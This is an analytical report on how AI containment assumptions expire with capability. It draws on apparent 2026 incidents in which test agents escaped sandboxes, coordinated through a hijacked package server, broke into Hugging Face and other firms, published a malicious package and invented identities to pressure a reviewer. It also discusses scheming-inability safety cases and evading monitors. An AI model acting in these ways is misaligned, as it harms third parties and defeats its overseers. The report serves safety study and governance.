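# Containment assumptions that expire as AI models become more capable

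## What containment assumptions are and how they expire

Containment is the set of measures an AI developer uses to limit what a model can reach, do or be used for. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. Every containment measure works only if certain assumptions about the model or its surroundings are true, for example that the model lacks some skill or that a test machine has no route to the internet. Developers check these containment assumptions against the models they have. When they build a stronger model, some of the assumptions become false even though the measures have not changed.

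### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the stages of building an AI model. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model a vast amount of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In post-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, the developer connects the model to other software, such as content filters, tools for web access and the "scaffolding" that lets it plan and carry out tasks on a computer as an agent.

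The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the developer freezes the weights before evaluation, testers examine the same model that people will use, and their findings hold until the next update.

The next update comes soon. Much of the recent gain in ability comes from post-training, which a developer can repeat without paying for pre-training again. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published the system card, or test report, for Mythos 5 in June. Mythos 5.1 followed about three months later, and Anthropic rated its hacking and cyberdefence abilities the strongest of any model it had released.

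Employees use a model well before the public does. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4 was used internally for roughly six months and Mythos Preview for at least six weeks. Internal models often have access to training infrastructure and the company's own code, and some versions lack the public product's safety filters. Two AI researchers told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that in many cases developers had deployed no internal safeguards. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen unnamed sources who say that Anthropic and OpenAI's newest internal models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain in tests. These anonymous accounts don't establish how large the problem is, but Anthropic's spokesperson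 acknowledged on the record, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Containment therefore has to work from training onwards, because that is when the developer knows least about the model.

### The layers and what they rest on

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses "containment" only for hard limits on what an agent can do. The main example is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting other systems. In a broader sense, containment includes every layer of protection between a model and serious harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has catalogued most of these layers. Developers filter dangerous material out of training data and train models to refuse harmful requests. They run classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and monitors that look for misbehaviour in an agent's work. They also decide who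 may use the model and which systems it may access. Security for the weights counts as a layer too, because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without the other layers.

None of these is complete by itself. The Forum notes that refusal training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying abilities in place. Probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, generally need retraining for each new model version. A team that forgets to retrain one may keep receiving scores that are no longer reliable.

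Five kinds of assumption hold the layers up:

- The model cannot do something. Example: it lacks the skill to find an unknown flaw in the software that isolates it.
- The model will not do it. Example: when the system denies a permission, the model stops and tells the user.
- The environment is sealed. Example: no machine on the test network has a working connection to the internet.
- People or monitors can follow what the model does. Example: an engineer who reads a command before approving it would recognise a harmful one.
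- The tests show what the model can do. Example: a model that solves 20% of a set of hacking exercises could not solve many more with better tools or more time.

Containment assumptions expire at different rates. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence for safety into means, motive and opportunity, and they expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme against its developer. It points out that the developer is actively working to introduce many of the underlying abilities, which makes the argument an odd one to rely on.

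Arguments from opportunity, which rely on sealed environments and working monitors, last longer if someone regularly attacks the controls to test them. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, since a sufficiently capable and widely used model may have both the means and the opportunity. Motive is hard to measure, and developers judge both motive and means largely from tests, so misleading tests would make those judgements wrong too.

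A control's containment margin is the gap between the level of ability it has been shown to withstand and the ability the model may have. A sandbox that has held against skilled human attackers has some margin over a model with a beginner's skills, but it may have none over that model's successor.

### Three routes to expiry

An assumption expires at the point where it stops being true, whether or not anyone has noticed.

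The most obvious reason a containment assumption expires is that the model improves, which can happen without a new model generation. Developers try out short-lived variants, add tools and extend scaffolding, and Delaney and colleagues warn that changes too small to matter individually can add up to a system notably riskier than the one the developer assessed. A company that builds on someone else's model is in an even worse position. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) observes that the supplier may update the model outside the company's control, so the company cannot count on the configuration it checked staying the same.

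A containment assumption can also expire when the model stays the same but its surroundings or scale of use change. Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives its model Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected out of hand twelve months earlier. Human oversight weakens in a similar way as use grows. Anthropic's coding agent used to ask for permission at each turn, on the assumption that users would read the requests. Users approved roughly 93% of them, and gave each request less attention the more they saw. The approval rate alone proves little, since most requests may well have been harmless. The falling attention is more worrying, because a check that works for ten commands a day may become a formality at several hundred.

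A test can also stop measuring what it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before deployment. A test can become too easy as well. Once every new model scores near the top, the score no longer separates a model that barely passed from one far beyond the test's range. Developers may also adopt continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing while people use it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that an evaluation of such a model would describe a version that no longer exists, though it adds that the technique is not yet used at scale in frontier models.

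### Why nobody notices

In a hypothetical case, a developer runs coding tests in a sandbox that has had an unnoticed flaw from the first day. Over two years, three generations of models complete 40,000 runs there and none gets out, so the security team counts the sandbox as a proven control. But these models never look for a flaw. When they meet a blocked connection, they report failure and end the run. A fourth generation, trained to keep working at hard problems for hours, meets the same blocked connection, keeps trying, and eventually finds the flaw.

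The expected number of escapes is N × a × s, where N is the number of runs, a is the share of runs in which the model looks for a way out, and s is the chance that it escapes in a run where it looks. For the older models a was zero, so the expected number of escapes was zero whatever the value of s, and the team could learn nothing about the sandbox's strength from 40,000 clean runs. They would have learned more from ten serious attempts by a hired attacker, though still not a great deal, because about 6% of the time ten independent attempts would all miss a flaw that lets through one attempt in four. If the new model looks for a way out in 2% of runs and succeeds in 5% of those, another 40,000 runs will produce about 40 escapes.

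The assumption that expired here was that models would give up before they found a way out of the sandbox. Older models did give up, which is why there had been no escapes, but nobody had listed this as a control. The team would have named the assumption that the sandbox was sealed, which had been false all along. The developer lost this protection when the persistent model began its first run, which may have been weeks before the first escape. During those weeks, every indicator the team had would have looked normal.

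AI differs in this from much conventional engineering, where, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, the justification for a system's safety largely stabilises after validation until the next design change or certification cycle. In the invented case, nobody altered the sandbox, so nothing prompted a review. The pattern has also appeared in practice. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped at sandbox limits where a more persistent one often kept trying, and that the company's existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour.

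### Ability and propensity

The sandbox arithmetic separates capability from propensity, which people easily confuse. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. In the sandbox example, a depends mostly on propensity and s mostly on capability. Training a model to respect limits lowers a but does not strengthen the sandbox.

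So a model that looks for a way out less often can still be more dangerous to contain. Suppose the fifth generation looks for a way out in 1% of runs, half the fourth generation's rate, but escapes in 20% of those runs, four times the fourth generation's rate. The same 40,000 runs would then produce 80 escapes instead of 40.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning that its behaviour best matched its developer's intentions, but rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The risk was higher because the model was more capable and was used more autonomously. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats Anthropic's analogy that a careful, seasoned mountaineering guide may put clients in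 greater danger than a careless novice, because the skilled guide takes them on harder climbs.

Propensity still matters. Anthropic credits safeguards and model training with steadily reducing the likelihood of failures, and a model that never looks for a way out will not find one. But "never" is a strong claim about a system that behaves probabilistically, and Anthropic accepts that training and classifiers shape only what an agent tends to do. It also found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It judged them tolerable at that model's level of ability, but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. More containment assumptions should be stated this way, together with the condition under which they expire.

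### Frontier safety frameworks

The main public tool developers use to keep safeguards in step with capabilities is the frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Companies began publishing these policies in September 2023, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, counts twelve. Nine set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections, and eight state conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Thresholds focus on what the model can do and do not by themselves reveal the assumptions behind the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave at least one framework a score of 10% for how clearly it outlines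 the assumptions on which its assurance processes depend.

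## How expired assumptions came to light in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models in their tests had acted on systems they were not meant to access. Almost all of these cases happened during cybersecurity evaluations. In a common format called capture-the-flag, testers hide data on a target machine and ask the model to break in and retrieve it. Testers usually switch off the misuse filters to see the most the model can do. Containment then depends on the sandbox, the instructions and the model's own restraint.

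### The model that kept trying

OpenAI published the first of these accounts on July 20. It described an internal model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods and that had already disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's rules, under which entrants submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox should have blocked this, but the model found a weakness in about an hour and posted its entry publicly.

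OpenAI had relied on models stopping at the edge of the sandbox, as earlier ones had done at the GitHub step, and its evaluations had missed the change. It noticed the new behaviour because only a limited group was using the model and the company was monitoring that use. It doesn't give a date for the episode. Only a training trick got out, but OpenAI couldn't take it back. Although the company closed the submission quickly, other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries went on to cite it.

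The same model exposed a second assumption, that a run is acceptable if every action in it passes a check. In another task, it used a series of steps that could each have looked harmless alone to get a login credential past a scanner built to stop that.

### The Hugging Face incident

In a much more serious case, OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The models were taking ExploitGym at the time, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software.

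The sandboxes for this test had no direct connection to the internet. They could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and that server could fetch packages from outside. OpenAI was therefore assuming that agents could use the server only to get packages. It was also assuming that agents working on separate tasks could not communicate with each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, the controls reflected the company's understanding of the threat "at the time". In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company adds that it had tested and validated the sandbox. The technical report gives these dates:

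- **April 20.** An agent writes a file of its own to the package server, the first known case.
- **May 8.** In a training run, an agent needs online documents that it can't reach. It tries to get internet access through the server and fails.
- **May 12.** An agent leaves a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes, and the server gradually becomes a message board.
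- **May 26.** Agents reach the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and several instances of forbidden internet access.
- **June 26.** Agents gain administrator control of the server.
- **June 27.** A monitoring tool raises an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run and see that agents are using the server to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
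- **July 5.** Heavy agent activity has knocked out the server the night before. Responders looking into the outage find the administrator-level compromise, take the server offline and revoke the agents' credentials.
- **July 7.** With a rebuilt server and the known routes blocked, OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations.
- **July 8.** Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw, which nobody had known about, and set up a new message board.
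- **July 11 to 13.** Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. They run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.
- **July 16 and 17.** Hugging Face announces a security incident. The next day OpenAI gets in touch as a customer, to ask whether the intruder has affected OpenAI's data.
- **July 19 and 20.** An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirms that it has already replaced two of them. OpenAI concludes that its own models were probably the intruder.

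The July 19 alert concerned misbehavior by other agents that was not part of the intrusion. Without that misbehavior, OpenAI might have continued to treat Hugging Face's announcement as a problem that didn't involve OpenAI.

Until late May, nobody noticed that the assumptions had expired. From then on, people at OpenAI kept seeing parts of the problem. One team saw the message board in May and on-call staff saw it in June, but the leaders handling the July 5 incident still did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. They treated the compromise as a security fault in one server and repaired that server. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response.

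The restart on July 7 depended on a fresh assumption, that the repairs had closed the ways out. It lasted about a day.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators looked mostly at July 7 to 13, left out the earlier training runs and OpenAI's response, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

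The most important finding for containment is that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent from the others. Once that isolation failed, the sandbox had to contain hundreds of agents pooling their work, and a containment margin estimated for a single agent no longer applied.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs.

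All three happened in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. A misconfiguration had left the environments connected to the internet, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew this, and the prompts stated that the models had no internet access.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to solve its exercise, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and attacked it in four runs. It downloaded user data and, in at least one run, deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the main public repository for Python. The repository removed it within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it, and the model had got into a security company's database. The third model was an internal research model roughly as capable as Mythos 5. When its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, the model went looking for it and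 broke into an unrelated organisation's systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. By the end of July Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth case while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Its first search, carried out by AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. One of these transcripts recorded a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a second configuration error, this time in Anthropic's software, stopped it from quitting. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and it also found the open connection and broke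 into a third party's machine.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is fairly reassuring, because the earlier search had failed by overlooking a group of transcripts and this one covered far more. The result still depends on Claude recognising misbehaviour by other versions of Claude.

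### AISI, Meta and Google

On August 4 AISI reported an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused.

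The activity ran from July 25 to July 28, when AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, and escaping would have gained an agent little. The failed assumption was that a model with an open connection would use it only for the task. AISI writes that it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

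Much less is public about the other two companies, Meta and Google. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Willison (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta's explanation that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model, Muse Spark, internet access. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called Meta's statement brief and vague. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective, but it has not said when the run took place or when it was discovered. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. A later post by Willison (2026) quotes a report that Irregular ran this test too.

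### The dispute over cause

Companies first blamed misconfiguration, and much of the press repeated that explanation. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the Meta and Anthropic incidents to configuration errors and contrasts them with OpenAI's, in which the agent found a previously unknown flaw. In a letter about the Meta case, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards and containment requirements. Her office criticized the companies but shared their premise that better-run tests would solve much of the problem. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) disagree, and expect similar incidents as agents become more capable, even with better security controls.

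Anthropic changed its position on this within about six weeks. On July 30 it called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model through a test). It argued that the models had some reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise, because the prompts had told them everything was simulated. It was also reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

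By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that the systems were real, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company conceded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. In September it added that it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, when its evidence was what Claude had said it believed.

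The September position is better supported, because Anthropic had run experiments by then. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labelled evidence that way in its written reasoning in only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment just before the model committed to publishing the malicious package, this time with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It dropped its original route only when told outright that the system was live on the public internet.

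The July example also proved less reassuring than it had seemed, because the research model's good behaviour may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised a real company, the model backed off within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

Other experiments support part of the July view. Opus 4.7 identified its target as real but assumed it had permission, and none of the original prompts had specified which systems were in scope. In replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. When Anthropic offered the research model a legitimate way to give up, the model always took it within four turns of finding that its target was gone. Anthropic was assessing its own models and relied heavily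 on AI graders, so METR's independent investigation, which the company has agreed to, could still change these findings.

One way to weigh the three explanations is to ask whether each incident would still have happened if a single thing had been different. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been properly sealed, and this seems right. The same was probably true at Meta. It was not true at OpenAI, which rebuilt its server and blocked the routes it knew about, but had agents back on the internet within two days of the rebuild because configuration couldn't fix a flaw the company didn't know existed.

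If the models had been equally capable but better behaved, a breach might still have happened. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that this can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public product. Propensity therefore mattered a great deal, but a hundredfold reduction applied to about 700 attackers would still leave about seven. This estimate is rough, since the agents recruited each other and seven might never have organised, but one agent with a working route out is enough for a breach.

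AISI's data suggest that the models also differed in propensity. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). A difference in ability is unlikely to explain all of that gap. The true difference could be smaller, though, because the runs were not independent. Later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind.

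Many of the models were working on tasks they could not complete, a fourth factor that the dispute tends to leave out. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have no solution. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Two of Anthropic's four models had lost their targets, and a third had tried for most of its run without success. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going outside the task. OpenAI calls its own incident an outlier produced by a rare combination of events, but that combination may not stay rare, because broken tasks are common in large test suites and developers deliberately train models to persist.

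### Which cases show expiry through capability

An assumption has expired through capability if it was true of earlier models and became false because a new model could do more, while the control stayed the same. Only some of the 2026 cases meet this definition.

OpenAI's long-running model is the best example of an expired assumption. As in the hypothetical sandbox with the unnoticed flaw, OpenAI had been protected because earlier models gave up. Whether "capability" is the right word is debatable, since much of the change was in persistence. A model that keeps going for an hour needs both the tendency to continue and the ability to do something useful with the time. OpenAI doesn't separate the two in its account, or say how many chances the earlier models had.

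The Hugging Face incident is partly a case of an expired assumption. The agents found several flaws that neither OpenAI nor the maker of the server software knew about, which weaker models would have been unlikely to do. But the message board required no flaw, because the agents used shared server credentials that OpenAI had given them. The model that did most of the damage was also comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. Unlike Sol, it had been trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and a developer who watched only for larger models would have missed that difference. From late May onwards, the greater failure was OpenAI's response to what its staff had seen.

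AISI's case is the most clearly documented, because the institute itself says it made a judgement for one generation of models and kept it for the next. The expired assumption was about how models would behave with an open connection, but greater ability made the consequences of being wrong more serious. An earlier model with the same freedom would probably have struggled to keep up several false identities in an argument with a human reviewer.

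Anthropic's four incidents are weak evidence that containment assumptions expire as models become more capable. The assumption that the environment was sealed had been false since at least January, regardless of which model was inside. In the three cases found in July, the models got into outside systems with basic, well-known methods. The looser assumption that a test range with only fictional targets is low-risk did expire, because having nothing valuable inside the range hardly matters if the agent itself is the danger. Anthropic says that such a range may appear low-risk, and that it needs to change how it models such threats as capabilities advance.

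Meta's explanation would put its case alongside Anthropic's. Too little is public about Google's to classify it.

### How long detection took

In every case with a published account, something other than the failed control raised the alarm. OpenAI found the compromised server because it crashed. Anthropic found three incidents because another company had announced one, and the fourth while preparing files for someone else. AISI took three days to detect the problem, the shortest delay among the cases with published dates, and relied on general security monitoring that it had not designed for the purpose. OpenAI's monitoring also raised alerts while tests were running, but staff let the run that triggered the June 27 alert continue, and the July 19 alert came six days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended.

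Anthropic needed only about a day to find incidents that were already in its records, some for three months or more. Nobody had seen a reason to look for them earlier, because everyone believed that the environment was sealed.

The delays below cover only incidents that somebody found and published, so they probably understate the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Each delay in the table runs from the first known event to when staff recognised it. The delay for the Hugging Face incident depends heavily on which event is counted as the first. After the first file on April 20, OpenAI took five weeks to notice anything and three months to connect its models with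 the intrusion.

| Case | Began | Noticed | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not published | Not published | Unknown | Monitoring of limited internal use |
| OpenAI: agents' message board | May 12 | Around May 26 | About 2 weeks | An internal team saw it, but incident leaders did not learn of it |
| OpenAI: control of the package server | June 26 | July 5 | 9 days | The server crashed |
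| OpenAI: renewed internet access and the Hugging Face intrusion | July 8 | July 20 | 12 days | An alert about separate activity |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | April onwards | July 24 | About 3 months or more for the earliest | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic: early Opus 4.6 | January | August | About 7 months | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days | General security monitoring |
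| Meta | Not published | Not published; confirmed August 5 | Unknown | Not published |
| Google | May | Not published; confirmed in September | Unknown | Not published |

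## Writing down what each control depends on

After OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to look, Anthropic found three incidents within about a day. Developers can give themselves a reason to look in advance by writing down what each control depends on and when someone will next check it. The established format is the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date its formal introduction to 1965, in Britain's nuclear industry. Carmakers, hospitals and military aircraft programmes have since adopted it.

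### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot reach the internet from a test machine. The evidence is that hired attackers spent a month trying to get out and failed. The argument has to explain why their failure is evidence that the model would fail too, for instance because the attackers were more skilled than the model and had longer to try.

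Writers of AI safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence. This omission matters for containment because the assumption that expires is often in the argument. For example, a safety case may rely on tests by attackers who are more skilled than the model. When a stronger model arrives, the test results stay the same, but the attackers may no longer be more skilled.

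A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. In the sandbox example, one defeater is that the attackers worked alone while the model will run as hundreds of copies. The developer can answer a defeater with more evidence or narrow the claim to avoid it. If neither is possible, someone with authority has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Buhl and colleagues, writing for AISI, concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier AI system. One open problem they list is how far anyone can rely on tests of a model's abilities. An incomplete case is still useful for containment because it shows which statements have to stay true.

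### Arguments that expire by design

For several years, developers mostly relied on inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm in question. For example, a model that did badly on a biology quiz was unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon.

These inability arguments expire because developers want many of the missing abilities and are trying to build them, as the examples in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* show. An agent that understands its own situation can do more work without help. Acting stealthily takes planning and creativity, which are also useful for ordinary projects. Deception requires understanding what other people believe, which a good chatbot also needs to do.

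In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported a forecast by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Test scores were already rising fast. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions on a biology test released that July. Human experts with internet access scored about 79%. Lawrence Chan of METR expected developers to argue instead that a model could not do dangerous things while they watched it closely, and said the field was "not at all" ready to test that claim.

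The forecast has held up fairly well. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic had already activated ASL-3, a stronger set of protections for more capable models. Anthropic was therefore no longer relying on inability alone, though this doesn't prove that the model was dangerous. Inability arguments about scheming lasted longer. Google DeepMind published a new one in May 2025, and Anthropic was still using a narrow one in April 2026.

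### DeepMind's two missing abilities

DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. According to the external review, DeepMind assumed that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness. A model with situational awareness knows what it is and where it is running, and can use that knowledge. DeepMind then claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

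If harm requires both abilities, a model that lacks either one can't cause it, so the case still holds if it is wrong about one of them. If there were a 10% chance of being wrong about each ability, and the two errors were independent, the chance of being wrong about both would be 1%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that deliberately did badly on tests, or testers who failed to bring out its best performance, would spoil the evidence on both abilities. DeepMind itself acknowledged this weakness.

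The reviewers also rejected the argument that it was enough for a model to lack either stealth or situational awareness, and recommended that DeepMind show that both were missing. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could still cause harm if its instructions contained the information it lacked. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight.

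An either/or case can also lose one of its two supports while its conclusion stays the same. If the next model passed the awareness tests, DeepMind could still make the same claim based on the stealth tests alone, but it would have no backup. Anyone who tracked only the conclusion would not notice that the containment margin had shrunk.

DeepMind supported its case with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The reviewers found two of the stealth tests informative. One asked the model to cover its tracks, and the other asked it to word forbidden content so that a monitoring classifier would miss it. They counted a third stealth test as weak evidence against DeepMind's case, because models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35–56% of the time.

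Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on the model noticing that it could not finish a task without editing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They add that a model with some awareness could still fail such tests because it lacked persistence. That doubt looks more serious after the 2026 incidents, since OpenAI's long-running model got past its sandbox largely by continuing to try.

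### What the external reviewers concluded

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months altogether. For each claim, they asked whether DeepMind's results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The results moderately supported the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show stealth or situational awareness on DeepMind's own tasks. They only weakly supported the broad claims that the model lacked the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

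These ratings differ mainly because of what DeepMind tested. The reviewers modeled a deployed AI system as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind had mostly tested one of them, the language model. A system with memory can learn about its surroundings over many sessions. Software that lets a model take long sequences of actions can also provide some of the stealth, because each step may look harmless on its own.

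The reviewers were less convincing about human oversight. DeepMind set its stealth threshold so high because it assumed that ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. The reviewers disputed this by citing two accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million after 45 minutes of bad orders. Neither accident involved concealment, and Knight Capital's loss was below the $1 billion that the reviewers use to define severe harm. The examples do show that one approved change can do enormous damage, so a model that wanted to cause harm might need to get only one past the people checking its work.

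They anticipated containment problems better. Their paper, dated April 27, 2026, warns that many copies of a model, each with limited permissions, could coordinate through shared resources and do things no single copy could. OpenAI's agents had left their first file on the package server a week earlier. The paper also describes a test sandbox with excessive permissions and an open internet connection, and rates the scenario moderately plausible. The model needs neither stealth nor situational awareness in that scenario, so the accident could have happened even if DeepMind was right about both abilities.

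The reviewers held DeepMind to a demanding standard. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a common way to counter a developer's bias towards its own product. They also judged the case as support for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it as research. They credited DeepMind with being unusually explicit about its reasoning. Most of its competitors have given reviewers much less reasoning to examine.

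### Stating when a case stops being valid

DeepMind put a time limit on its argument, which covers "immediate successors" to the tested model within four months. DeepMind makes a similar assumption in its model card, where it treats a model's staying below an alert threshold as evidence about models built before the next round of tests. The reviewers object that the four-month limit is informal and not tied to anything measurable.

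The four-month limit was also short compared with the time a review takes. It ran from May 2025 to around September, about seven months before the review appeared. Even if the reviewers had started on the day of publication, they would have finished about a month before the limit expired.

They propose that every case should include re-evaluation triggers, which are events that reopen it, such as a model update, a jump in test scores or a new use. It should also state its validity boundaries, meaning the model versions, settings and levels of ability beyond which it no longer holds. The developer should monitor the system in use and add near misses and odd behaviour to the record of hazards. They warn that without such a mechanism, even a well-built case "degrades silently".

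For DeepMind's case, one boundary might be that the argument no longer holds if a model passes any two of the awareness tests, or if the developer gives it memory that lasts between sessions. An engineer could check either condition in minutes. Deciding whether a new model is an "immediate successor" takes judgement, however, and the person deciding may be under pressure to release it.

### How the premises changed with Mythos Preview

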